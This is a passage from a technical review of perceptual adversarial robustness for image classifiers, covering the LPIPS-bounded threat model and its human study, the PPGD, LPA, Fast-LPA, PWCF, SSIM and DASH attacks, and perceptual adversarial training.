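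A short calculation gives a sense of how much change a limit such as ε = 0.5 allows. With AlexNet, LPIPS compares activations from five layers, after the network has set negative values to zero. Two normalized lists of non-negative numbers have a squared distance of at most 2, so the total over five layers is at most 10, and d is at most √10 ≈ 3.16. A limit of 0.5 allows a squared total of 0.25, or 0.05 per layer if all layers contribute equally. If the change is also the same at every position, each list of activations can turn by an angle θ where 2(1 − cos θ) = 0.05, which is about 13 degrees.

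The same limit would allow the activations at one position in forty to change completely while the rest stay the same, if some image produces those activations. LPIPS thus shares a weakness of L2, because a slight change everywhere can add up to the same total as a drastic change in one place.

### Self-bounded and externally bounded distances

The definition does not specify which network supplies φ. In an externally bounded attack, φ comes from a network other than the one under attack. For example, the attack might target a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, while AlexNet is used to measure how far the altered image is from the original. In a self-bounded attack, the target classifier is also used to measure this distance, so it determines which changes are small enough to be allowed.

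The choice of network affects the scale of the limit. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, distances from AlexNet tended to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore set the limit at 0.5 for AlexNet and 0.25 for the self-bounded version when they compared the two versions of an attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from four attacks based on pixel changes, warping or recolouring had an average distance of 1.13 using AlexNet and 0.88 using a ResNet-50 trained with perceptual adversarial training.

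A self-bounded distance changes whenever the classifier's weights change, while an external distance stays fixed during training. So under a self-bounded distance, the same ε can permit different images at the beginning and end of training. It can also do so for two finished classifiers, which makes their accuracies under self-bounded attacks hard to compare. Except in experiments on the attacks themselves, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to measure distance when evaluating all their classifiers.

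A self-bounded limit also restricts changes to the activations that the classifier uses to choose a label. In ResNet-50, the last activations LPIPS compares feed directly into the final classification step. To change the label under a tight limit, the attacker has to exploit small changes in the relative sizes of these activations, or changes in their overall strength, which normalization hides from LPIPS. An AlexNet limit doesn't directly constrain the classifier's activations, and a change that hardly affects AlexNet may affect them greatly. External limits can therefore give the attacker more ways to change the label.

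### The study on Mechanical Turk

Laidlaw and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether LPIPS reflects what people see in adversarial examples. Each participant saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an altered copy for one second each, then said whether the two were the same or different. The test closely resembles the second experiment of Zhang and colleagues, but it uses images made to mislead a classifier instead of ordinary distortions.

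The altered copies came from seven attacks. Five were the L2, L∞, JPEG, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks. The other two, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), search within a limit on LPIPS distance, which the researchers computed with AlexNet in this study. They ran each attack at three strengths against a classifier they had trained to resist it. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, an average of five per pair. An even split would give each of the 21 combinations of attack and strength about 133 pairs.

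The table shows the percentage of "different" answers, with each attack's limit in brackets. L∞ and L2 limits are on a scale of 0 to 255 per value, PPGD and LPA limits are LPIPS distances, and the other attacks have their own units.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% (2) | 11% (4) | 39% (8) |
| L2 | 8% (600) | 12% (1,200) | 51% (2,400) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
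| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

Participants also answered "different" for 4.1% of pairs in which the images were identical, so a rate of 6% or 7% is close to what an invisible change would produce. One correction assumes that a share s of people see the change and that the others answer "different" 4.1% of the time. The observed rate is then s + 0.041(1 − s), so a rate of 9% would mean that about 5% of people saw the change, and a rate of 27% would mean that about 24% did.

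These rates apply to brief viewing. Someone who could study the two images side by side would probably notice more. The results also show that visibility has no sharp threshold of the kind in the definition of ε\*. For most of these strengths, only some people notice the change, so researchers must decide what detection rate still counts as imperceptible.

### A correlation of 0.94 between averages

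For each combination of attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance of the images with the share that people noticed. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS with AlexNet, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line. L2 and SSIM correlated less strongly with people's answers. Even LPIPS with an untrained network had a higher correlation than L2, which is encouraging for self-bounded training, where an untrained classifier supplies the distance at the start.

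The comparison supports LPIPS over L2 as a common scale for attacks as different as noise, warping and recolouring. However, within each attack, people noticed more images as the strength increased, so any measure that grows with the size of the change will correlate reasonably well with their responses. Ordering different attacks correctly is harder, and a single correlation over all 21 combinations doesn't separate this from ordering strengths within an attack.

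The 0.94 correlation also describes averages, not individual images. Suppose that three attacks have average LPIPS distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and that people notice 10%, 30% and 50% of their images. The three points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1. Yet within each attack, people might notice the images with the smallest distances and miss those with the largest. Adversarial training limits the distance for each image, so it relies on LPIPS being accurate for individual images, which the 0.94 correlation does not establish.

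In an earlier version of the paper, Laidlaw and colleagues reported a larger study with a different question. Participants saw each pair for two seconds and chose the image they believed was the original, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected 37,000 answers on 7,400 pairs, covering PPGD, LPA and 12 other attacks, some of which imitated snow or fog. AlexNet again gave the highest correlation of the networks compared, at 0.84. The later study's higher figure of 0.94 could be due to either its new question or its smaller set of attacks. The earlier result makes it less likely that the link between LPIPS and visibility depends on one way of asking the question, but the strength of the correlation clearly varies with the study's design.

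### How visible changes are at a fixed LPIPS limit

The evidence for a fixed limit is weaker than the evidence for ranking attacks. At the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, people noticed 9% of PPGD images and 27% of LPA images. This gap of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be chance. With 133 pairs per combination, it is about four standard errors, even if the five answers to each pair are counted as one.

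One possible explanation is that PPGD often stops short of the limit, while LPA gets closer to it. This would be compatible with the high correlation, which is based on the images' measured distances, not the limits. But the threat model includes everything up to the limit, so LPA gives a better idea of what a determined attacker can reach. Halving the limit to 0.25, the smallest in the study, reduced the rate at which people noticed LPA's changes to 14%, or about 10% after correcting for false alarms.

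Kettunen and colleagues found extreme failures of LPIPS but did not establish how often a search for a classifier's errors would produce them. At a limit of 0.5, people who saw the images for one second missed most LPA changes, so such failures were not the usual result. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't ask participants to label the images, so the results cannot show whether any of the visible changes altered what the picture appeared to contain.

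The changes made by the other attacks are not equally visible at their limits either. Laidlaw and colleagues used the study to choose comparable attack strengths, and ran their main tests on ImageNet-100 at medium strength. At that strength, people noticed 42% of ReColorAdv images but only 11% of L∞ images. A classifier's errors under ReColorAdv therefore include many images with visible changes, which the perceptual threat model is supposed to exclude.

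The next table mixes attack strengths to compare attacks at similar visibility. For each attack, it uses a strength at which people noticed between 9% and 17% of the images. Success is the share of attacks that misled a classifier trained against the same attack.

| Attack and strength | Noticed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv, small | 14% | 14.8% |
| JPEG, medium | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv, medium | 17% | 34.7% |
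| L∞, medium | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, medium | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD, medium | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, small | 14% | 76.5% |

LPA and PPGD succeeded most often, although people noticed their changes no more often than those of most other attacks. This supports the claim that familiar attacks miss many damaging changes that are hard to see. The comparison is not exact, because each attack was tested on a different classifier, one trained against that attack. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the attack is weak or that the training works well.

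### The overlap diagram

Laidlaw and colleagues also argued that the neural perceptual threat model covers the narrower ones. Their diagram uses three overlapping ellipses to show the ImageNet-100 test images on which L2, StAdv and LPA could mislead a classifier. The LPA ellipse almost completely covers the other two. According to the diagram, LPA misled the classifier on 72.4% of the test images. Only about 0.5% were vulnerable to L2 or StAdv but not to LPA, while at least 9.7% were vulnerable to LPA alone.

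The diagram compares sets of vulnerable photographs, whereas a threat model is a set of changes. Suppose an L2 attack fools the classifier on a photograph of a dog by adding noise at an LPIPS distance of 0.9, and LPA fools it with a different change at a distance of 0.4. The photograph belongs in both ellipses, even though the L2 change lies outside an LPIPS limit of 0.5. An attacker who could replace each photograph with any other picture would succeed on all of them, so this attack's ellipse would cover all the others. The overlap is therefore evidence that LPA is strong and finds weaknesses the other two attacks miss, but it doesn't show that every L2 or StAdv change falls within the LPIPS limit.

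A direct test would measure the LPIPS distance of each L2 and StAdv image and count how many exceed the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues came close to this on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. The average AlexNet distance of the attack images was 1.13, which is 13% above the training limit of 1 for the AlexNet version. For the self-bounded version, the average was 0.88, which is 76% above the limit of 0.5. At least some of the pixel, warping and recolouring attacks must therefore have produced images beyond the training limit.

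A deliberate search can also find small pixel changes that fall outside the LPIPS limit. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes a search on ImageNet-100, within an L∞ limit of 0.05, that found changes with a large LPIPS distance although the pictures still showed the same things. Kettunen and colleagues had already done the same within an L2 limit. Laidlaw and colleagues present the human study in their abstract as "validating our threat model". The study supports LPIPS as a better guide to visibility than L2, but neither the correlation nor the diagram shows that the LPIPS limit contains all the invisible changes. If perceptual adversarial training protects a classifier against warping or recolouring, part of that protection may have to extend to changes beyond the limit.

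## Algorithms that search the LPIPS-bounded set, 2020–2025

The neural perceptual threat model defines which altered images an attacker may use, but not how to find the ones a classifier gets wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues designed three algorithms to search for them. PPGD and LPA, the two attacks from the Mechanical Turk study, test trained classifiers, and Fast-LPA generates altered images for training. All three only approximate the worst permitted change, so a classifier that resists them may still fail on images that a stronger search would find.

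### Why an LPIPS limit is hard to search

When the limit is on pixel changes, PGD's step and projection both have simple formulas. Under L2, the best small step follows the gradient of the loss. Under L∞, it moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Projection under L2 scales the whole change down to the limit, so with a limit of 1, the change (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Projection under L∞ cuts off each value of the change at the limit, which gives (1, 1).

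Neither operation has a simple formula under LPIPS, because a neural network computes the distance. The effect of changing one pixel on the LPIPS distance depends on all the other pixels. L2 and L∞ limits produce convex sets, in which the straight line between any two members stays inside the set, so every image outside has exactly one nearest point inside (measured by L2). The set permitted by an LPIPS limit may not be convex, so an image outside it may have several nearest points. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) write in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* that methods based on PGD handle only L1, L2 and L∞ limits because they need a projection formula.

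For the quantity to be maximized, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a margin loss:

$$\mathcal L(f(x),y)=\max_{i\neq y}\big(z_i(x)-z_y(x)\big)$$

Here z_i is the classifier's raw score for class i, and y is the correct class. If a picture of a dog scores 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", the margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero, because a wrong class then has the highest score.

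### PPGD: the best step of a given perceptual length

PPGD adds slight random noise to the original image, then alternates between a step and a projection, as PGD does. To choose the step, it treats both networks as if they responded in proportion to small changes. A change δ then raises the margin loss by g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss. It also changes the list of activations that LPIPS compares by Jδ, where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how quickly each activation responds to each pixel value. If the step may have an LPIPS length of at most η, the problem becomes

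$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

At the best step, the gradient of the loss must be a multiple of the gradient of the squared length ‖Jδ‖², which is 2JᵀJδ. Otherwise a small sideways move would raise the loss without lengthening the step. Solving for δ and scaling the result to length η gives

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^\top J)^{-1}g}{\|J(J^\top J)^{-1}g\|_2}$$

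For example, suppose that an image can change in only two ways, u and v. Let J have the diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 and zeros elsewhere, and let the gradient be (1, 1). Both changes then raise the loss equally, but LPIPS is four times as sensitive to u as to v. A step with η = 0.1 takes four calculations:

1. JᵀJ has the diagonal entries 4 and 0.25, so its inverse has 0.25 and 4.
2. Multiplying the inverse by the gradient gives the direction (0.25, 4).
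3. Multiplying this direction by J gives (0.5, 2), so its LPIPS length is √4.25 ≈ 2.06.
4. Scaling the direction by 0.1 / 2.06 gives the step (0.012, 0.194).

This step raises the loss by 0.012 + 0.194 = 0.206. A plain gradient step of the same LPIPS length changes u and v by about 0.0485 each and raises the loss by only 0.097.

The optimal step moves v sixteen times as far as u because the formula divides by the squares of the sensitivities, which differ by a factor of four. PPGD therefore favours the changes to which LPIPS is least sensitive. Kettunen and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in their Hessian analysis. If people are also insensitive to v, the step is a strong attack that is hard to see; otherwise, it exploits an error in LPIPS and the change may be obvious. People missed most PPGD changes in the Mechanical Turk study, so the second outcome was not typical.

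### Approximating the step with conjugate gradients

The formula is impractical for real images. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so JᵀJ would have about 22.7 billion entries. Laidlaw and colleagues instead solve JᵀJδ = g approximately with the conjugate gradient method. This avoids building the full matrix, because the method only needs the product of JᵀJ with one vector p at a time.

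PPGD computes each product in two steps. To find Jp, it moves the image by a thousandth of p, measures the change in the activations, and multiplies that change by 1,000. It then applies Jᵀ to the result with one backward pass through the LPIPS network.

PPGD uses five conjugate gradient iterations per step. In the example with u and v, starting from zero, the first iteration gives a multiple of the plain gradient (1, 1), and the second gives the exact direction (0.25, 4). With 150,528 variables, an exact solution could take that many iterations, so five give only a rough approximation. The early iterations mostly determine the step's components along the directions to which LPIPS is most sensitive. PPGD therefore probably uses the insensitive directions less than the exact solution would, which would weaken the attack but might also keep it from exploiting the worst errors in LPIPS.

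### Two ways back inside the limit

When a step takes the image outside the limit, PPGD can use either of two projection methods.

Bisection searches the straight line between the altered image and the original for a point at exactly the permitted LPIPS distance, ε. Such a point always exists because the distance varies continuously from zero at the original to more than ε at the altered image. Ten halvings locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

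Newton's method changes the image in the direction in which the LPIPS distance falls fastest, and uses the slope to estimate how far to go:

$$\tilde x\leftarrow\tilde x-\frac{d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon+s}{\|\nabla d\|_2^2}\,\nabla d$$

The constant s = 0.01 sets the target slightly inside the LPIPS limit. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the image is within the limit, which usually takes two or three rounds.

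The two methods can produce quite different images. In the example, a change (u, v) has the distance √((2u)² + (0.5v)²), so the distance of (0.3, 1.2) is about 0.85. If the limit is 0.6, bisection multiplies both parts by 0.71 and ends at (0.21, 0.85). Newton's method reaches about (0.09, 1.13) in two rounds. It removes most of u, which adds a lot of LPIPS distance for its size, and keeps nearly all of v. If u and v still raise the loss equally, the gain falls from 1.5 to 1.22 with Newton's method and to 1.06 with bisection.

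Laidlaw and colleagues write in one part of their appendix that they used Newton's method for projection throughout, and in another that they used bisection throughout. Their results suggest that they used Newton's method. For a classifier trained with self-bounded perceptual adversarial training on ImageNet-100, their main table reports an accuracy of 29.2% under PPGD and 2.4% under LPA. Their separate test of projection methods gives 28.7% and 2.4% with Newton's method, but 45.2% and 4.2% with bisection.

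### LPA: a penalty in place of repeated projection

LPA allows the image to leave the permitted set during the search and charges a penalty for the excess:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\;\mathcal L(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and equals λ times the excess distance outside it. Suppose that near the limit, each extra unit of LPIPS distance raises the margin loss by 5. With λ = 1, the penalty rises by only 1 per unit, so the search goes further out. With λ = 10, the penalty rises faster than the loss, so the search turns back. If λ were very large from the start, the penalty would dominate as soon as the image crossed the limit, and the classifier's loss would have little influence.

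The right weight differs between images, so LPA tries several. Laidlaw and colleagues adapted this approach from a 2017 attack by Carlini and Wagner on L_p distances. It works as follows:

1. Add slight random noise to the original image and set λ to 0.01.
2. Run a round of gradient steps on the loss minus the penalty.
3. If the image is outside the limit at the end of the round, multiply λ by 10. Start the next round from the current image.
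4. After five rounds, project the image into the permitted set if it is still outside.

The weight can therefore rise through 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Within each round, the LPIPS length of step t out of T is

$$\eta=\varepsilon\cdot 0.1^{\,t/T}$$

With a limit of 0.5 and 40 steps, the LPIPS step length falls from 0.47 to 0.05, so the search takes large steps early in the round and makes finer adjustments later. To take a step of the right length, LPA makes a trial move of L2 length 0.1 along the gradient and measures its LPIPS distance. If the trial move covers 0.02 in LPIPS, an LPIPS step of 0.05 needs an L2 length of 0.25.

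LPA uses LPIPS to set the length of each step but not to find the best direction for that length. In the example with u and v, while the image is inside the limit, LPA would take the plain gradient step, which gains less than half as much as PPGD's ideal step. Yet LPA is the stronger attack in nearly every test. One likely reason is that LPA can pass through images outside the limit on the way to ones inside it, whereas PPGD returns to the limit after every step. LPA may also benefit from taking more steps. In testing, Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPGD 40 steps and LPA up to five rounds of 40. They did not separate the effects of these two differences.

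Both attacks require a lot of computation. With AlexNet as the distance network and three rounds of Newton's method per projection, the formulas of Laidlaw and colleagues give about 520 forward and 520 backward passes per image for PPGD, and about 605 forward and 405 backward passes for LPA. A 200-step PGD attack, which they used for some of the pixel-based tests, needs 200 of each.

### Fast-LPA: a cheaper search for training

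Perceptual adversarial training has to repeat the search for every batch of images, so Laidlaw and colleagues simplified LPA into Fast-LPA. Fast-LPA runs a single round of ten steps instead of five longer rounds. λ rises from about 1 to 10 as 10^(t/T), while the step size shrinks as in LPA. Fast-LPA also omits the final projection. With these changes, it needs close to the same amount of computation as ordinary PGD training.

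Fast-LPA omits the projection, so it can return an image outside the limit. In training, this only means that the classifier sometimes trains on larger changes than the limit allows. In evaluation, errors on images outside the limit would count against the classifier, so Laidlaw and colleagues do not use Fast-LPA for evaluation.

In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured how often Fast-LPA's images exceed the LPIPS limit. With the margin loss and a limit of 0.5, 41.6% of the images exceeded the limit, and 56.8% stayed within it and misled the classifier. If the limit were ignored, the reported success rate could be as high as 98.4%.

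### How much the result depends on the attack's settings

Laidlaw and colleagues attacked one perceptually trained classifier on ImageNet-100 with eight versions of PPGD and LPA. The distance limits differ because the two networks measure distance on different scales. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Network that computes LPIPS | Limit | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
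|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The classifier itself | 0.25 | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 0.5 | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The projection method changes the result by up to 16.5 percentage points, whereas it would make no difference if the search found an adversarial example whenever one existed. Accuracy under any single attack is therefore only an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy within the threat model. For example, accuracy under self-bounded LPA is 53.8% with Newton's method but 39.6% with bisection, using the same network and limit, so the 53.8% figure overstates robustness.

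Newton's method works better with AlexNet and worse with the classifier's own distance. This may be because a self-bounded distance compares the same activations that determine the label, so the quickest way to reduce it may also undo the change that misled the classifier. With AlexNet, the distance and the label are less closely linked, so Newton's method can reduce the distance while preserving more of the attack.

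The gap between the two distance networks is even larger. Under the strongest version of each attack, accuracy is 39.6% with the self-bounded distance and 2.4% with AlexNet. Part of this gap may come from the limits, since a factor of two only roughly matches the scales of the two distances, and part may arise because a self-bounded limit constrains the classifier's own activations more tightly. A high score under a self-bounded attack is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust to every change that is small under another network's distance.

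### PyGRANSO: checking the attacks with a general solver

One way to judge PPGD and LPA is to give the same problem to a solver built for other purposes. *NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) introduced PyGRANSO, a PyTorch version of the MATLAB solver GRANSO. It handles problems in which both the objective and the constraints are non-convex and have points where the slope changes abruptly. The LPIPS attack has both difficulties because the classifier and the distance network contain units that replace negative values with zero. In the paper's example, the user supplies only the image to be changed, the margin loss and the requirement that LPIPS be at most 0.5, and PyGRANSO computes the gradients automatically.

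At each iteration, PyGRANSO builds a simple local model of the objective and the limits and uses it to choose a direction. If that direction reduces the violation of the limits too little, PyGRANSO lowers the weight of the objective and chooses again. LPA makes a similar trade-off through λ, but adjusts λ only between rounds. PyGRANSO then searches along the direction for a suitable step length. It stops when the violation is small and the image is close to a stationary point, where no small permitted change would improve the objective to first order. PPGD and LPA have no such test and stop after a fixed number of steps.

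PyGRANSO was slow when used without modification. Every value in an image must lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to 3,072 separate requirements for a CIFAR-10 image and far more for a large photograph. Liang and colleagues used a technique called constraint folding to combine these requirements into one. They calculate how far each value lies outside its range and require the L2 length of the resulting list to be zero. If three values are 1.3, −0.4 and 0.5, the violations are 0.3, 0.4 and 0, and the combined violation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The combined requirement is equivalent to the separate ones. It introduces a kink at zero, but PyGRANSO can handle kinks. They named the resulting method PWCF, for "PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding".

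Two further changes helped. The first was to cap the margin loss at 0.01, because any positive value is already a successful attack and raising it further may leave the constraints unsatisfied. The second was to run the solver briefly from ten random starting points and continue from the most promising one, for up to 400 iterations in the perceptual tests.

Liang and colleagues compared PWCF with the three perceptual attacks on the whole ImageNet-100 validation set. The target was a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with AlexNet as the distance network, and the limit was 0.5. An attack succeeded only if its image misled the classifier and stayed within the limit. They tested both the margin loss and cross-entropy, a common training loss that grows as the classifier assigns a lower probability to the correct class.

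| Attack | Outside the limit, cross-entropy | Successful, cross-entropy | Outside the limit, margin loss | Successful, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 73.8% | 3.54% | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| PPGD | 5.44% | 25.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| LPA | 0% | 80.5% | 0% | 97.0% |
| PWCF | 0.62% | 93.6% | 0% | 100% |

PWCF with the margin loss found an adversarial example within the LPIPS bound for every image. The model still classified a few percent of images correctly under LPA at this bound only because LPA failed to find the adversarial examples that existed. LPA came close to PWCF, though, and the comparison confirms that LPA is much stronger than PPGD.

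Liang and colleagues measured a 38.5% success rate for PPGD, far below what the original paper's results imply. Laidlaw and colleagues reported that their AlexNet-trained classifier was right on 75.7% of unaltered images and 31.1% of images under PPGD. The attack's success rate was therefore about 69% if errors on unaltered images count as successes, or 59% if they do not. The two groups may have used different settings, and the choice of projection alone had shifted PPGD's result by 16.5 points in the earlier test. The 38.5% figure is therefore better evidence of PPGD's sensitivity to its settings than of its potential strength.

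On the same classifier with an L2 limit of 4.7, the improved PGD from AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 42.4% with cross-entropy and 44.1% with the margin loss, while PWCF reduced it to 42.5% and 43.5%. These results differ by less than two percentage points, whereas the success rates of LPA, PPGD and PWCF under LPIPS range from 25.5% to 100%. Reported accuracy under an LPIPS limit therefore depends far more on the quality of the search than accuracy under an L2 limit does.

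PWCF can also search for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the classifier makes an error. On 85 ImageNet-100 images, every distance it found was well below 0.5. Liang and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is too large for a reasonable limit. The result shows that a test at 0.5 is too severe to distinguish between classifiers if it defeats all of them on nearly every image, but not that people would notice the permitted changes, which depends on human vision. Measuring the smallest distance avoids choosing a single limit and identifies the most vulnerable images, though a search can only find an upper bound on that distance.

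The solver also affects the kind of change an attack produces. Liang and colleagues divided the L1 length of each change by its L2 length, a ratio that is higher when the change is spread over more pixels. On 500 ImageNet-100 images, LPA and PWCF produced different distributions of this ratio under the same LPIPS limit. Liang and colleagues argue that training with one solver may leave a classifier vulnerable to permitted changes that another would find. The difference in ratios makes this plausible, but establishing it would require training a classifier with one solver and attacking it with another.

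PWCF may be too slow to replace Fast-LPA in training. In tests with limits on pixel changes, it took about ten times as long as AutoAttack's improved PGD to search for the largest loss. Liang and colleagues recommend it for evaluations where reliability matters more than speed.

### Attacks limited by structural similarity

Simpler perceptual measures can make the search easier. Hameed and György used SSIM, the older index of brightness, contrast and structure, because its formula separates into two manageable parts:

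$$S_1=\frac{2mn+C_1}{m^2+n^2+C_1},\qquad S_2=\frac{2c+C_2}{s^2+t^2+C_2},\qquad \mathrm{SSIM}=S_1\cdot S_2$$

Here m and n are the average pixel values of the original and altered images, and s and t are the standard deviations. The covariance c measures whether the two images are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images have an SSIM of 1.

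The striped patch from the earlier comparison of pixel distances has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the average to 0.6 and leaves the pattern unchanged. With the usual constants for a scale of 0 to 1 (C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009), S₁ is 0.984 and S₂ is 1, so SSIM is 0.984. Shifting the stripes by one pixel keeps the average at 0.5 but swaps light and dark everywhere, so the covariance becomes −0.09 and SSIM falls to −0.99. An SSIM limit would allow the brightening but exclude the shift, although both results are recognizably the same stripes.

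A single limit on SSIM does not define a convex set of permitted images, but separate lower limits on its parts, S₁ and S₂, do if the search stays among images that are not strongly negatively correlated with the original. Hameed and György therefore replaced the single SSIM limit with four requirements, two for the limits and two for the region in which they are convex. Each requirement has its own penalty weight. The attack adjusts the image and all the weights at every step, raising a weight while the image violates its requirement. Because the classifier is still non-convex, the method does not guarantee the best attack.

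They also tried starting from the result of the elastic net attack, which penalizes a combination of L1 and squared L2 distance. On an MNIST classifier trained against PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.3, PGD at that limit succeeded on only 7% of the images. The elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or almost all of them. In the worst cases, the elastic net attack destroyed the digits, while the SSIM attack left them legible.

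The comparison with PGD is uneven because the SSIM attack had no L∞ limit. In one published example, it changed a pixel by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result shows that legible changes outside the training limit can mislead the classifier, but it does not show that adversarial training failed within that limit. The comparison with the elastic net attack is more informative because neither attack had an L∞ limit and the SSIM version improved legibility with only a small drop in success rate.

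### DASH: combining pixel attacks under a perceptual loss

*DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025), short for Differentiable Attack SearcH, combines existing attacks instead of searching directly over pixels. It runs ten attacks, including PGD and the FAB attack from AutoAttack, and takes a weighted average of the images they produce. The averaged image becomes the input to another stage, which runs the attacks again with its own weights. An extra option in each stage passes the image on unchanged.

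DASH learns the weights by minimizing

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=1.3\,f_y(x_a)+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x_a)\big)$$

where x_a is the final altered image and f_y is the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Reducing this confidence by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.13, so it is worth a fall in SSIM of up to 0.13. The search adjusts only a handful of weights for each stage, instead of thousands of pixel values, but it can reach only images that some mixture of the existing attacks produces.

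Nafi and colleagues treat SSIM as a penalty rather than a strict limit. They state that an attack cannot strictly clip an image to an SSIM or LPIPS limit, so they keep adjusting the weights until SSIM reaches a chosen threshold. This claim is too strong for LPIPS. No formula gives the nearest permitted image, but bisection along the line back to the original can always find an image that satisfies the limit.

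DASH performed well against adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench. On one CIFAR-100 model, it had an average success rate of 99.77% and an SSIM of 0.944. Two diffusion-based attacks did worse on both measures. AdvAD succeeded 79.14% of the time with an SSIM of 0.832, and DiffAttack succeeded 77.24% of the time with an SSIM of 0.912. Nafi and colleagues report that using LPIPS instead of SSIM in the loss gave similar results.

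These success rates are not comparable with scores under a fixed pixel limit. Each L∞ attack in the mixture can change each pixel value by up to 7 levels out of 255, but each stage starts from the previous stage's output, so the total change can exceed 7 levels. The target models were trained with variants of standard adversarial training, so the results are evidence about classifiers trained on pixel limits, not about perceptual adversarial training.

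## Training on perceptual attacks and what it costs, 2020–2021

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with a perceptual attacker. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the minimum over a maximum that Mądry and colleagues had introduced, and replaced the pixel limit with an LPIPS limit:

$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{ce}(f(\tilde x),y)\Big]$$

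Here θ_f denotes the weights of the classifier f, x̃ is the altered image, and d is the LPIPS distance. The cross-entropy loss 𝓛_ce is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. In L_p training, the constraint on the maximum would be ‖x̃ − x‖_p ≤ ε, which permits the same pixel changes for every image, except those that push pixel values out of range. An LPIPS limit permits different changes for different images, because the network used to compute the distance may respond strongly to a change in one image and weakly to the same change in another.

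In practice, the two halves of the formula use different losses. Fast-LPA, which generates the training images, maximizes the margin loss, while the weight update minimizes cross-entropy. Both losses rise as the correct class's score falls relative to the others, but the image with the highest margin loss doesn't always have the highest cross-entropy.

### One training step

A single step of PAT goes as follows:

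1. Draw a batch of labelled images, 50 for CIFAR-10 or 128 for ImageNet-100.
2. Classify the unaltered images and exempt those that the classifier gets wrong from the attack.
3. Run ten steps of Fast-LPA on each of the others.
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the whole batch, with the attacked images in their altered form and the exempt ones unaltered, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

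Training then generates a new attack for the next batch, because the new weights may correctly classify an image that the old ones got wrong. On CIFAR-10, the 100 passes through the training images add up to 100,000 updates to the classifier, a ResNet-50 with about 23.5 million weights.

### Attacking only correctly classified images

The exemption in the second step comes from *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019), which aimed to improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a single L∞ limit of 8 levels was too large for some images, where it lowered accuracy, and needlessly small for others. Balaji and colleagues therefore gave each training image its own limit. PAT uses one limit for all images and adopts only the rule for misclassified images.

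Laidlaw and colleagues tested the rule by training a self-bounded classifier on CIFAR-10 without it, attacking every image. Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%, but union accuracy, the share of images that withstood all the pixel, warping and recolouring attacks in their test, rose from 21.9% to 26.8%. One plausible reason the rule improves clean accuracy is that the classifier learns more from an unaltered image it cannot yet recognize than from a harder version of it.

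Under this rule, training starts out almost as ordinary training, and more images are attacked as the classifier improves. An untrained classifier gets about one CIFAR-10 image in ten right by chance, so about five images in each of the first batches of 50 are attacked. On ImageNet-100, it gets about one in 128 right. The rule also saves time, because the exempt images need no search for an attack.

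Even without the rule, Fast-LPA already changes some images more than others. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, measured the L2 size of the changes that several attacks made to CIFAR-10 test images. PGD's changes were about the same size for every image, but Fast-LPA's were larger when the classifier was more confident in the correct label.

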